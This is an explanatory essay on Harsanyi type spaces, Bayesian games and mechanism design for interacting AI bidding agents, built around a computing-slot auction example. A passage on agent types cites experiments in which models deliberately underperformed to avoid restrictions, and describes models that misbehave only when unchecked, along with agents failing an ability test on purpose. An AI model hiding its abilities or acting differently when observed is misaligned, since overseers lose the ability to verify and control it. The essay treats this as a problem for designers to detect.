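# Harsanyi type spaces and Bayesian games in the design of mechanisms for interacting AI agents

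## The problem of agents who do not know each other's aims

A Bayesian game is a mathematical model of parties whose choices affect one another and who each have information the others lack. The economist John Harsanyi introduced the model in three papers of 1967 and 1968. Its central concept is the "type", a label for everything that one party privately knows, including its beliefs about the other parties. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules that lead self-interested parties to a desired result, such as giving a scarce resource to whoever needs it most. Economists have long used Bayesian games and mechanism design together to study auctions and contracts among people and firms. Both apply equally to AI agents, meaning programs that bid, buy or negotiate on someone's behalf.

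### Two agents and one slot of computing time

Suppose a cloud provider has one hour on a large computing cluster to sell for tonight, and two firms want it. An AI agent bids for each firm. The hour is worth 10 to a firm whose job is urgent and 4 to a firm whose job is routine (all amounts are in thousands of dollars). Each agent knows whether its own firm's job is urgent or routine, but not the other firm's. Each agent submits one sealed bid, in whole numbers, and the provider sells the hour to the higher bidder at the price it bid. If the bids are equal, the provider tosses a coin.

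Game theorists call the two agents players. A player's strategy is a complete plan for what it will do in every situation it might face. Here, that means a bid for an urgent job and a bid for a routine one. A player's payoff is a number that measures how good the outcome is for it. The winner's payoff is the value of the hour minus the price, and the loser's is zero. The firm an agent acts for is its principal, and in this example the agent's payoff is assumed to equal its principal's gain.

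The problem would be easy if both agents knew everything. Suppose agent 1's job is urgent, agent 2's is routine, and both agents know this. Agent 1 bids 4 and agent 2 bids 3, so agent 1 wins and gains 6. If agent 1 bid higher, it would pay more for the same hour. If it bid 3, a coin toss would decide whether it gained 7 or nothing, for an average gain of 3.5. Agent 2 gains nothing, but to win outright it would have to pay more than the hour is worth to it. Neither agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. A set of strategies with this property is called a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash, who defined it in 1950.

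A game has complete information when all the players know its rules, including each other's payoffs, and incomplete information when some of them do not. Those players may not know what the others want, what the others can do, or how much the others know.

### Why the guessing does not stop

Now neither agent knows the other's job. Agent 1 has an urgent job and thinks there is a 3 in 5 chance that agent 2's job is routine. It guesses that agent 2 would bid 3 for a routine job and 6 for an urgent one. If so, a bid of 7 would certainly win and gain 3. A bid of 4 would win only if agent 2's job were routine, gaining 6 in that case and 3.6 on average. So agent 1 should bid 4. If it thought agent 2's job was more likely to be urgent than routine, it should bid 7 instead.

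An urgent agent 2 has no reason to bid 6 in particular, because its best bid depends on what it believes about agent 1. If it is sure that agent 1's job is routine and expects a bid of 3, it needs only 4 to win. If it is sure that agent 1's job is urgent and expects a bid of 4, it needs 5. To be certain of winning the hour, agent 1 must therefore bid 5 in the first case and 6 in the second, and in both cases it does better to secure the hour than to gamble on a bid of 4. To choose between 5 and 6, agent 1 needs a view about what agent 2 believes about agent 1's job. But agent 2's expectation of agent 1's bid depends in turn on what agent 2 thinks agent 1 believes about it, so each step of the reasoning requires another.

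Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, blamed the slow progress of the theory of incomplete-information games on an infinite regress of expectations. Player 1's first-order expectation concerns player 2's payoffs. Its second-order expectation concerns player 2's first-order expectation, that is, what player 2 thinks player 1's payoffs are. Its third-order expectation concerns player 2's second-order one, and so on without end. The number of expectations at each order also grows with the number of players. Among ten agents, each has to form 9 first-order expectations and 81 second-order ones.

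It may seem odd to credit a program with beliefs of any order. The theory asks for little here. Harsanyi calls a player Bayesian if it assigns probabilities to whatever it does not know and then picks the strategy with the highest average payoff under those probabilities, and he defines the probabilities through the player's own choices. An agent "believes" that a routine rival is 60 per cent likely if it bids as something with that estimate would bid. (Whether actual AI agents bid consistently enough to fit this description is a separate matter, and one for experiment.)

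### What game theory lacked before 1967

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already distinguished complete from incomplete information in the 1940s, in the book that founded modern game theory. Later work dealt almost entirely with complete information. Harsanyi regarded this as a major deficiency, since people in business, politics and war so often lack full information about their situation.

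According to Gul (1997), in *A Nobel Prize for Game Theorists*, economists seldom studied cases where one person knew something that another did not, partly because the models available to them either had no uncertainty or assumed that everyone shared the same view of the odds. They could imagine such cases, but stating only that player 1 knows a fact and player 2 does not is too little to determine what either will do. A model must also specify what player 2 knows about player 1's knowledge, what player 1 knows about that, and so on.

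William Vickrey had already analyzed auctions with privately informed bidders in 1961, and Gul notes that his model had the structure Harsanyi would later use. Vickrey had solved a particular problem, and Harsanyi went on to argue that every problem of unequal information could take the same form. Harsanyi credits Robert Aumann with showing how to overcome the technical difficulties of defining probabilities over the infinite stack of beliefs. But Harsanyi thought the resulting models would still be extremely cumbersome, and he wanted a way to avoid them.

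Harsanyi presented a first version of his three-part paper at a conference in Princeton in April 1965 and revised it after discussions in Jerusalem that autumn with Aumann, Michael Maschler and Reinhard Selten. Part I, published in November 1967, sets out the basic model. Part II, of January 1968, defines equilibrium for such games, and Part III, of March 1968, examines when the players' separate beliefs can come from a single probability distribution. Economists were slow to take the papers up. According to Gul, economists who did some of the best-known work of the 1970s on markets with unequal information struggled with questions Harsanyi had already settled, because they did not know his papers. Harsanyi shared the Nobel prize in economics with Nash and Selten in 1994.

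### The lottery over types

Harsanyi avoided the regress by replacing the game that nobody could analyse with one that has the same strategies, payoffs and beliefs. The new game begins with a lottery that determines every player's private characteristics. All the players know the lottery's odds, but each sees only its own part of the result.

Harsanyi's own example was two firms competing on price, each unsure of the other's costs and finances and of how much the other knows about its own. He represents this with four chance events. Two fix the firms' costs and resources, and two fix how much each firm learns about its rival. Each firm sees the two events that concern it, one of each kind. The information events replace the endless layers of beliefs about beliefs, because they make what a player knows about its rival another private characteristic, like its costs. Harsanyi calls all of a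 player's private characteristics together its type.

The computing slot allows a smaller version. Suppose that both agents know how often each combination of jobs comes up, in evenings out of every hundred:

| | Agent 2's job is urgent | Agent 2's job is routine |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1's job is urgent** | 10 | 15 |
| **Agent 1's job is routine** | 15 | 60 |

Tonight agent 1 sees that its own job is urgent, which leaves only the 25 evenings in the top row. Agent 2's job is routine on 15 of them, so agent 1 puts the chance that agent 2's job is routine at 15/25, or 3 in 5. This is a conditional probability: the probability of one thing once another is known to be true. If agent 1's job had been routine, the bottom row would have given 60/75, or 4 in 5. Agent 1 can also work out what agent 2 thinks. If agent 2's job is routine, agent 2 puts the chance that agent 1's job is routine at 4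 in 5, and if agent 2's job is urgent, at 3 in 5. The same arithmetic gives the higher layers of beliefs, so one table of four numbers replaces the infinite list.

The agents now know all the rules of the game, including the lottery. The only thing they don't know is one move that chance has made. Game theorists call this imperfect information, and a card player who cannot see the other hands is in the same position. Harsanyi turned incomplete information into imperfect information, which game theorists had known how to handle for years.

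A player's type can describe what the player is able to do as well as what it values. For instance, an agent may not know whether its rival has authority to bid above 5. Harsanyi treats a forbidden action as available but with a ruinous payoff for the player who takes it. Uncertainty about abilities then becomes uncertainty about payoffs, which the type already covers.

Harsanyi concedes that the lottery in this construction is unrealistic, since a firm does not first exist without a cost structure and then draw one. He offers another reading, in which chance draws the players themselves from populations of possible players with different characteristics. This reading fits AI agents better than people, because a vendor may well run the same software for thousands of principals with different instructions. A more serious worry is that everything above depends on both agents using the same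 table, and two programs from different companies, with different data, may not. Harsanyi knew that beliefs could be inconsistent in this way, and devoted much of Part III to the problem.

### The designer does not know either

So far the auction rules have been fixed. The designer is whoever sets them, here the cloud provider. Suppose the provider wants the hour to go to an urgent job if there is one. If it knew how urgent each job was, it could assign the hour itself. But only the two agents can tell it, and both have a reason to exaggerate.

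Suppose the provider asks each agent whether its job is "urgent" or "routine". It gives the hour free of charge to the agent that says "urgent", and tosses a coin if the answers match. Consider an agent that has a routine job and expects the other agent to answer truthfully. By the table, the other job is routine with probability 4/5, so an honest answer wins the hour with probability 2/5 and is worth 1.6 on average. A false "urgent" wins with probability 9/10 and is worth 3.6. Both agents will therefore say "urgent" every night, and the provider will not learn which jobs are urgent.

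What the provider has set up is a mechanism, though a bad one. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, gives the general form: a set of messages that each agent may send, and a function that turns the messages into an outcome. The idea goes back to Leonid Hurwicz, who between 1960 and 1973 described economic institutions as systems for exchanging messages and asked when participants would have an incentive to follow the rules. (Novikov, like many writers on the subject, uses "principal" for the designer. Here the word always means the person or firm for whom an agent acts.)

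The usual solution is a transfer, a payment to or from an agent that depends on the messages. The provider could charge a fixed fee for the answer "urgent", whether or not the agent wins the hour. That answer raises an agent's chance of winning by one half whatever the other agent says, and the increase is worth 2 to an agent with a routine job and 5 to one with an urgent job. Any fee between 2 and 5 therefore makes the truthful answer better for both kinds of agent, whatever they believe about each other. Beliefs matter, however, if an agent that answers "urgent" pays only when it wins. With the odds in the table, an agent with an urgent job that expects the other to answer truthfully will then accept a price of up to 6.25 before it prefers to say "routine". It would accept a higher price if it thought an urgent rival more likely. A provider that wants the highest price that still brings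 truthful answers therefore needs to know what the agents believe about each other, as well as what the hour might be worth to them.

Harsanyi imagines an outside observer who has all the information that the players have in common and none that is private to any of them. This observer knows how probable each combination of the agents' types is, but not which types the agents actually have. Much of mechanism design assumes that the designer is in exactly this position. The assumption is convenient, but it may credit the designer with too much knowledge.

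### Why AI agents raise the question now

According to Novikov, learning AI systems became both participants in mechanisms and designers of them in 2023. The 2026 holiday season was the first in which AI assistants that can find deals and complete purchases were widely available to shoppers, according to Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026). An analyst told the programme that most shoppers were not yet willing to let the assistants spend their money, so the assistants may handle little trade so far. But a retail consultant in the same report expected advertising aimed at them to become more like a bidding system, with sellers competing to be included or to offer the lowest price. In such a system, a seller does not know what the shopper would pay, the assistant does not know the lowest price the seller would accept, and whoever runs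 the bidding knows neither.

### The order of the work

Writing or judging rules for agents like these can be done in stages. The designer first lists the types each agent might have and the beliefs that go with each type. The next steps are to justify using this list in place of an endless chain of beliefs, and to choose a prior, the probability distribution that serves the same purpose as the table above. The designer can then solve the game, which means finding what each type will do under given rules, and look for rules that make honest reporting in each agent's interest. If the agents' types are related, as the two firms' jobs are, the designer can also use one agent's report to set what another pays. Because the assumptions about beliefs may be wrong, the designer has to find out how much of the mechanism still works when they are, and then run it with actual AI agents, which may not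 bid as the theory predicts.

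## Writing down what each agent knows and believes

The cloud provider needs a type space before it can predict how the two agents will bid under any set of rules. A type space lists the types each agent might have, with the belief that goes with each type. The list is very short for two firms and one hour of computing, but a longer one is built the same way.

### Listing the types for the computing slot

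The provider starts by listing the possible states of nature. Each state specifies the facts outside the agents' minds that affect someone's payoff, which here are the values the two firms place on the hour. Each firm's value is either 10 or 4, so there are four states.

Next it writes down what each agent may privately know. Agent 1's only private information is what the hour is worth to its own firm, so it has two possible types, high if the hour is worth 10 and low if it is worth 4. The same goes for agent 2.

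Each type then needs a belief, a probability distribution over the states and the other agent's types. The quickest way to supply the beliefs is a joint table. Suppose the firms are in the same business and are usually busy on the same nights, so that the odds are now these:

| | Agent 2 is high | Agent 2 is low |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 is high** | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| **Agent 1 is low** | 0.1 | 0.4 |

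If agent 1 is high, it puts the probability that agent 2 is also high at 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. If agent 1 is low, it puts that probability at 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. Agent 2's beliefs about agent 1 are the same, because the table is symmetric. The provider could also have written down the four beliefs separately, but beliefs written that way may not be consistent with any single table.

Finally, the provider checks that the list is complete, meaning that no belief refers to a type outside it. Suppose a high agent 1 gave some probability to an agent 2 whose job is worth 7. The provider would have to add that type of agent 2, together with its belief about agent 1. That belief might give probability to yet another type, which the provider would also have to add.

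Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, impose a version of this check on a mechanism for several AI agents. Every type the designer considers possible must be certain that the other agents' types are also ones the designer considers possible. They also assume that no agent rules out an event that the designer gives some chance. Both conditions are weaker than a common prior, since the agents and the designer can still disagree about the odds.

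### From the table to the chain of beliefs

As with the earlier table, we can calculate each agent's belief hierarchy, the full chain of its beliefs about beliefs. For example, a high agent 1's first-order belief is that agent 2's value is 10 with probability 0.8.

Agent 1's second-order belief is a joint belief about agent 2's value and first-order belief. Agent 1 assigns probability 0.8 to the case where agent 2 has a value of 10 and believes with probability 0.8 that agent 1's value is 10. It assigns probability 0.2 to the case where agent 2 has a value of 4 and believes with probability only 0.2 that agent 1's value is 10.

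The third-order belief adds what agent 2 thinks about agent 1's beliefs. With probability 0.8, agent 2 is high and assigns probability 0.8 to agent 1 being high and 80 per cent sure that agent 2 is high, and probability 0.2 to agent 1 being low and 20 per cent sure that agent 2 is high. With probability 0.2, agent 2 is low and assigns 0.2 to the first of these possibilities and 0.8 to the second.

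Averages make the pattern easier to see. A high agent 1 expects agent 2 to assign, on average, a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 to agent 1 being high. At the next order the average is 0.608, and at order n it is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6ⁿ, which approaches the prior probability of 0.5 that a firm's job is high. But the averages don't fully describe the beliefs. An agent 2 known to be 68 per cent sure that agent 1 is high will bid differently from one that is 80 per cent sure with probability 0.8 and 20 per cent sure with probability 0.2.

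Bergemann and colleagues think that present AI systems may lack sophisticated higher-order beliefs, but that nobody yet knows whether they do. They include such beliefs in their model because future systems may reason about one another better than people do.

### The formal Bayesian game

Manea, in *Bayesian Games*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, defines a Bayesian game as a list of six items, (N, A, Θ, T, u, p):

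| Item | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| N | the players | agents 1 and 2 |
| A | the actions open to each player | bids in whole numbers |
| Θ | the states of nature | the four pairs of values |
| T | the possible types of each player | high and low, for each agent |
| u | each player's payoff, given the state and everyone's actions | value minus price for the winner, zero for the loser |
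| p | each type's belief about the state and the other players' types | 0.8 and 0.2, from the table |

The game has a common prior if a single probability distribution over states and types yields every belief in p by conditioning. The joint table is such a distribution, so the example has a common prior.

Write s₂(t₂) for the bid that agent 2's strategy assigns to its type t₂. If agent 1 has type t₁ and bids b, its expected payoff is

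Σ p₁(θ, t₂ | t₁) × u₁(θ, b, s₂(t₂)),

where the sum runs over all states θ and all types t₂ of agent 2. Suppose that agent 2 bids 6 if high and 3 if low. A high agent 1 that bids 5 loses to a high rival and gains 5 against a low one, so it expects 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.

An agent's expected payoff depends on which types are known. Suppose agent 1 plans to bid 5 if high and 3 if low. Ex post, when everybody's type is known, it gains 5 if it is high and its rival is low. If both are low, they tie at 3, and agent 1 has a half chance of gaining 1, for an expected gain of 0.5. Otherwise it gains nothing. At the interim stage, when agent 1 knows only its own type, it expects 1 if it is high and 0.4 if it is low. Ex ante, before it knows its own type, it expects the average of the two, 0.7.

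Whether a bid counts as a mistake also depends on the stage at which it is judged. Against this rival, the best interim bid for a high agent 1 is 7, which always wins and gains 3. Ex post, that bid is too high on one evening in five, when the rival is low and a bid of 4 would have won. Agent 1 still made no error, because it could not have known the rival's type when it bid.

Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, calls the ex ante stage a metaphor, and Manea notes that many situations have no such stage. At the interim stage, Manea treats each type as a separate player, which turns the auction between two agents into a game among four. If the ex ante stage is only a metaphor, a high agent and a low agent can make different forecasts of the rival's bids. For software, however, the stage can be real. A developer who writes a bidding program before any job arrives has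 to choose bids for both types at once, and will probably use the same forecast for both.

### How other kinds of ignorance become ignorance of types

The slot example involves uncertainty only about values. Harsanyi lists three things that a player may not know about a game: what physical outcome the players' actions will produce, how much some player values each outcome, and which actions some player can take. He reduces all three to uncertainty about payoffs. A payoff is the value of the outcome that the actions produce, so a player who is unsure of the outcome or its value is unsure of the payoff. Harsanyi assigns a ruinous payoff to any action a player cannot take, so uncertainty about which actions are possible also becomes uncertainty about payoffs.

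The modeller can often choose whether to treat an unknown fact as uncertainty about which strategies are available or about their effects. In Harsanyi's example, an army does not know how many guns the enemy has. If one of the enemy's strategies is "fire half of the guns", the army knows the enemy can do it but not how much damage it will cause. In an equivalent description, the strategy is "fire 200 guns", and the army does not know whether the enemy has enough guns to do it.

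Uncertainty about information takes one more step, which is to restate it as uncertainty about actions. Suppose agent 1 does not know whether agent 2 has seen tomorrow's price for computing time. Only an agent that has seen the price can follow the plan "bid 6 if tomorrow is expensive and 3 if it is cheap", so agent 1 does not know whether this plan is among agent 2's available actions.

Harsanyi writes a player's type as a pair (aᵢ, bᵢ). The first part holds what player i privately knows about payoffs, and the second holds the features of its beliefs that others do not know. Facts that nobody knows drop out, because each player can average over them. If the hour is worth 12.5 when the cluster stays up and nothing when it fails, and the firm puts the chance of failure at 0.2, the model can record the hour as worth 10. (If agent 1 might hold either of two opinions about the failure rate, it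 needs a separate type for each.)

### The same value with different beliefs

In the two-type table, anyone who learns an agent's value also learns its beliefs. This is a special feature of the table, and it is easy to build in without noticing. Suppose that agent 1's firm sometimes has to rerun a failed job before morning. The hour is then worth 10, as in a busy season, but the reason has nothing to do with the other firm. Let this happen on a fifth of the nights when the firm would otherwise have been low:

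| | Agent 2 is high | Agent 2 is low |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 is high** | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| **Agent 1 has a rerun** | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| **Agent 1 is low** | 0.08 | 0.32 |

When agent 1 has a rerun, it has the value of a high agent but the beliefs of a low one, since it assigns probability 0.02/0.10 = 0.2 to a high rival. Agent 1 now has three types but only two payoff types, where a payoff type is the part of a type that fixes the agent's own payoffs. The new row also changes agent 2's beliefs. A high agent 2 now assigns probability 0.84 to agent 1's value being 10, up from 0.8.

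The difference in beliefs is enough to change agent 1's bid. Suppose again that agent 2 bids 6 if high and 3 if low. A high agent 1 expects 3 from a bid of 7 and only 1.2 from a bid of 4, so it bids 7. With a rerun, a bid of 7 still gives 3, but a bid of 4 gives 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, so agent 1 bids 4. A provider that asks each agent only what the hour is worth will get the answer 10 from agent 1 in both cases and won't learn that its beliefs differ.

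### What the type of an AI agent contains

In Bergemann and colleagues' model of interacting AI agents, an agent's type consists of the actions it can carry out, its payoff for every state and every combination of the agents' actions, and its belief hierarchy about the state and the other agents' abilities and payoffs. In their single-agent model, the type also includes the precision of the signal about the state that the agent will receive after reporting to the mechanism.

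Harsanyi would have encoded the set of feasible actions in the payoffs. Bergemann and colleagues keep it separate because any agent can claim that the hour is worth 10 to its principal, but an agent cannot demonstrate an ability it lacks. It can still hide an ability it has. *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) introduced the idea of limiting what an agent can claim, by letting the messages it can send depend on its true type. The paper also shows when a designer can still consider only mechanisms in which agents report their types.

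Bergemann and colleagues express the limit as an order on types. Type t ranks above type t′ if t can pass every test that t′ can pass. An agent can claim to be its own type or any type below it. The order is transitive, so if t can pass for t′, and t′ can pass for t″, then t can pass for t″.

Suppose that some agents can pause a job and resume it later without losing work. The provider wants to know which ones, so that it can interrupt them in an emergency. It asks each agent to pause and resume a short trial job. Only agents with this ability can pass, but they may fail on purpose if they expect the provider to interrupt only those that passed. With two possible values and two levels of ability, each agent has four possible types. An agent that can pause its job can claim to be any of the four, while an agent that cannot pause can lie only about its value.

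Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments, including some in which models deliberately underperformed after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. They add that a model can behave this way without understanding the situation. If developers retrain the models they catch misbehaving, the remaining models will include those that misbehave only when nobody is checking. The assumption that models cannot fake abilities is weaker in practice than it looks, because it depends on the test. A model that has memorised the answers can pass without having the ability.

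Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, extends this account to types that change over time, and distinguishes what an agent can do from what the mechanism permits it to do. This distinction helps decide what belongs in a type. If a firm has privately told its agent not to bid above 5, the limit belongs in the agent's type, because the provider cannot see it. If the provider itself bans bids above 20, the ban is a rule of the mechanism that everybody knows. Tian also distinguishes verification, which limits the claims an agent can make, from monitoring, which produces evidence about what the agent is like or does. The trial job is verification, and a log of how the winner uses the hour is monitoring.

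### Whose type it is

The example has assumed so far that an agent's payoff equals its principal's gain. When a language model does the bidding, the firm's instructions may not reflect what the hour is worth to the firm, and the model's behaviour may not match the instructions. Suppose the hour is worth 10 to the firm, but a manager writes "get us the slot if the price is reasonable" and the model bids as if the hour were worth 7. The provider needs the 7 to predict the bid and the 10 to judge whether the hour went to the firm that needed it most.

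A type that predicts an agent's behaviour has to describe the model together with its instructions. Bergemann and colleagues likewise say that, in most settings, an analysis of an AI system's preferences must take its instructions as given. The principal's true value is then a further unknown for the designer, and the agent's report is evidence about that value only if the instructions conveyed it and the model followed them. If two firms use the same model, their agents are still separate players because they have different instructions and information, but the provider should expect them to have the same abilities and make similar errors.

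### Preferences that move with the prompt

If the instructions are part of the type, a small change in their wording could produce a different type. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) objects on these grounds to standard mechanism design, which assumes that each agent has one fixed set of values. The same model with the same task may rank the outcomes differently under two prompts. Guo concludes that truthful reporting fails in the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, in which each agent pays for the loss its presence causes the others. The proof gives this payment the wrong sign, so it does not establish the conclusion. With the usual sign, an agent whose prompt is fixed can do no better than report the values it has under that prompt.

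The objection is stronger when the mechanism itself changes the prompt. An AI agent reads the rules of the auction, and perhaps messages from other agents, in the same text as its instructions. The theory requires that an agent's type exist before the mechanism and stay the same whatever rules the provider picks. This requirement is violated if the provider's wording alters how much the agent is willing to pay.

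Models differ widely in how sensitive they are to framing. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), 30 models chose between short-term and long-term rewards in differently framed scenarios. The framing moved some models' choices by more than 20 percentage points and hardly changed the choices of others.

The slot example assumes that an agent's payoff is a fixed value minus the price. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested the same assumption in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave a model a description of a person's preferences and asked for the most the person would pay for an item. They also gave it two items with listed prices and asked how far the price of one would have to change before the person was indifferent between them. Suppose the model says that a traveller would pay at most $300 for one flight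 and $360 for another. If the listed prices are equal, it should also say that the better flight could cost $60 more. Across six models and examples with flights, apartments and hotels, the answers often disagreed, particularly between the two kinds of question. Ford and colleagues compared averages over repeated calls, so random variation between calls does not explain the result. The figure of 10 may therefore depend on how the provider asks.

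Bergemann and colleagues reply that talk of an AI system's preferences can be just shorthand for coherent behaviour. If a system's choices are stable and consistent, an observer can describe them as if the system maximised some utility, whatever goes on inside it. Economists treat people the same way. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) provides some support for this. It fitted utilities to the pairwise choices of seven language models in four subject areas, and these utilities predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4 per cent and a minimum of 88.9 per cent. But these were choices between described outcomes, and the study also reports a gap between the fitted utilities and how the models behave.

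Evidence on the choices that models make in practice is less favourable. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites one study that found only moderate coherence in these choices and another in which behaviour often diverged from the values the models professed. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models made investment choices with a single token. Their answers were coherent about the economic content, but also changed with features that should not matter, such as the order of the options and which other options were available. Longer reasoning might reduce these effects, but the study does not settle whether it would.

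The reply therefore holds for an agent with a fixed prompt and answer format, and becomes doubtful as either varies. Bergemann and colleagues expect commercial pressure to make future systems more coherent, which is plausible but still a forecast. For now, the provider can estimate values with the same wording and kind of question that the auction will use, and can treat different instructions as different types.

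### Mistakes in the list and how they show

Leaving out a type does the most damage when the provider has tuned its rules to the types that remain. Take the earlier rule that gives the hour to the agent that answers "urgent", tosses a coin if the answers match, and charges for an "urgent" answer only if it wins. With the two-type table, a high agent that expects an honest rival will answer "urgent" at any price up to 8.33, so the provider might charge 8. With a rerun, agent 1 thinks its rival is probably low. If it answers "urgent", it wins with probability 0.9 and expects 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If it answers "routine", it wins with probability 0.4, pays nothing and expects 4. It will therefore answer "routine", and may lose a coin toss to a firm for which the hour is worth only 4. The provider can find this mistake by later comparing the answers with the jobs, because some jobs reported as "routine"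 will have been urgent.

A provider that lists values without beliefs makes a similar error for every agent. When agents with the same value bid differently, the differences then look like noise or bad programming. A missing value is easier to spot than a missing belief, because if no listed type has a value above 10, a bid of 12 makes no sense for any of them.

Some errors in the beliefs are easier to notice than others. If a belief refers to a type that is not on the list, the calculation of the hierarchy stops when it reaches that type. But if the provider adds the rerun to agent 1's types and forgets to update agent 2's beliefs, every calculation still works, and agent 2 in the model is certain that reruns never happen. The error will show only when the real agent 2 bids as if reruns can happen.

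Providers are more likely to make two mistakes with AI agents than with people. A provider may take a failed test as proof that an agent lacks an ability. It can check by rerunning the test under conditions where passing doesn't lead to restrictions. A sudden improvement suggests that the agent had been hiding the ability. A provider may also assume that an agent's values are fixed when they depend on the prompt. It can check by rewording the rules without changing their meaning and seeing whether the agent's bids change.

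None of these checks can prove that the list is complete. However many types the provider lists, an agent could hold a belief about the other agents that no listed type includes. Bergemann and colleagues avoid this problem by working in the universal type space, which contains every coherent belief hierarchy.

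## Why one type space can hold every infinite hierarchy of beliefs

Computing a type's belief hierarchy takes only arithmetic, as the two-type table showed. A universal type space must also do the reverse and contain a type for every coherent hierarchy. Harsanyi proposed types as a substitute for hierarchies in 1967, but he did not prove that types could replace all of them. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir proved this in 1985 for a large class of problems, and later authors extended the theorem and found its limits.

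Heifetz and Samet (1999), in *Coherent beliefs are not always types*, call a hierarchy the explicit description of an agent's beliefs and a type the implicit one. A hierarchy is cumbersome but leaves out no possibility, because it needs only the states of nature. Types are easier to use, but they depend on a list that somebody chose. If every hierarchy has a type, the provider can use types without losing generality.

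### Building the levels of belief

Two states of nature are enough to show the construction. Suppose both firms' values are known and the only uncertainty is whether the cluster will stay up for the whole hour. Let S = {up, fails} be the set of states of nature, and let Δ(X) be the set of all probability distributions over a set X.

An agent's first-order belief is a member of Δ(S). With two states, the probability that the cluster stays up is enough to describe this belief, so each possible first-order belief corresponds to a number from 0 to 1.

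A second-order belief is a distribution over pairs, each made up of a state and a number between 0 and 1, which is the other agent's first-order belief. Agent 1 might believe the following:

| The cluster | Agent 2's probability that it stays up | Agent 1's probability for this row |
|---|---|---|
| stays up | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| stays up | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| fails | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Agent 1's belief has to be joint because agent 2's confidence may be evidence about the cluster. On these figures, agent 1 thinks the cluster will stay up with probability 0.9. If agent 1 learned that agent 2's number was 0.5, it would lower this probability to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Separate beliefs about the cluster and about agent 2's number would not include how the two are related.

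A third-order belief is a distribution over the state, the other agent's first-order belief and the other agent's second-order belief, where each possible second-order belief is itself a whole table like the one above. The sets from which the agent's beliefs come are:

- first order: Δ(S)
- second order: Δ(S × Δ(S))
- third order: Δ(S × Δ(S) × Δ(S × Δ(S)))

The fourth order adds the other agent's third-order belief, and so on. A hierarchy is an infinite list μ₁, μ₂, μ₃, … with one belief from each set.

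### Coherence, and certainty that the others are coherent

The second-order table already contains a first-order belief, since the two rows in which the cluster stays up add to 0.9. This is called the marginal of the joint belief. If agent 1's separate first-order belief were 0.7, its hierarchy would be inconsistent, and agent 1 would put two different prices on the same bet about the cluster. A hierarchy is coherent if, for every n, ignoring the highest level of μₙ₊₁ gives μₙ.

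An agent with coherent beliefs can still think that another agent's beliefs may be incoherent. For example, agent 1 could be coherent and still give some probability to an agent 2 with a first-order belief of 0.5 and a second-order belief whose rows add to 0.7. No single probability distribution matches both of those beliefs, so no type could represent that agent 2.

The construction therefore also requires common certainty of coherence. Agent 1 must be certain (assign probability one) that agent 2 is coherent, certain that agent 2 is certain that agent 1 is coherent, and so on.

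### Joining the levels into one belief

A coherent hierarchy is an infinite list of beliefs, while each type should have a single belief. Some events involve every level of the hierarchy at once. For example, both agents may be certain that the cluster will stay up, each certain that the other is certain, and so on without end. No finite order of belief can establish this, so an agent needs a belief about the other's whole hierarchy to assign the event a probability.

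A theorem that Andrey Kolmogorov published in 1933 supplies that belief. Suppose a coin is tossed forever, and someone writes down the probabilities for the first toss, then for the first two tosses together, then for the first three, and so on, with each list agreeing with the one before it. Kolmogorov showed that exactly one probability measure over infinite sequences fits all the lists. This measure gives a probability even to events that no finite number of tosses can settle, such as heads coming up infinitely often.

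In a hierarchy, the levels of agent 2's beliefs take the place of the tosses. Agent 1's second-order belief gives the joint distribution of the state and agent 2's first level. Its third-order belief adds agent 2's second level. Coherence is the agreement between lists that the theorem requires, so a coherent hierarchy of agent 1 determines one probability measure over the state and agent 2's entire hierarchy.

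The proof has one delicate step, from finite to countable additivity, and the later disputes are all about it. The finite levels give probabilities that are finitely additive, meaning that they add up correctly for any finite number of events that do not overlap. Ordinary probability theory requires countable additivity, meaning that the probabilities also add up over an infinite sequence of such events. Equivalently, if each event in an infinite sequence lies inside the one before and no outcome belongs to all of them, their probabilities must fall to zero.

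Suppose the probabilities of the events did not fall to zero, and all stayed above 0.1. We could choose a closed set inside each event, keeping most of the event's probability, so that each closed set lies inside the one before. Now suppose the space is compact, which means roughly that an endless sequence of points must cluster around some point in the space. (The interval from 0 to 1 is compact if it includes its endpoints, but the whole number line is not, since a sequence can run off to infinity.) In a compact space, nested closed sets that are not empty always have a point in common. This point would belong to every event, which contradicts the assumption that no outcome does. If S is compact, then so are Δ(S) and the sets at all the later levels, so the argument works for the whole hierarchy.

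In a 1993 paper, Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel impose common certainty of coherence by repeated elimination. They start with all the coherent hierarchies and remove those that give positive probability to the other agent's hierarchy being incoherent. In each later round, they remove those that give positive probability to the other agent having a hierarchy removed in the previous round. Let T be the set of hierarchies that survive every round. Each hierarchy in T determines one probability measure over S × T, the set of pairs of a state and a surviving hierarchy of the other agent.

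The reverse also works. Take any probability measure over S × T. If we ignore the other agent's hierarchy, we get a first-order belief. If we keep only the first level of that hierarchy, we get a second-order belief, and so on. The resulting list is coherent, and joining its levels gives back the measure we started with. Hence

T ≅ Δ(S × T).

The sign ≅ means that the two sets correspond one to one, with nearby types corresponding to nearby beliefs. A type is thus the same thing as a belief about the state and the other agent's type. With three or more agents, the T on the right becomes a list of types, one for each other agent.

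T was built from S level by level, without any mention of types, and the formula is a fact about T that had to be proved. The formula is therefore not circular, even though types appear on both sides. Harsanyi's definition of a type had the same apparent circularity, and the theorem shows that it is harmless.
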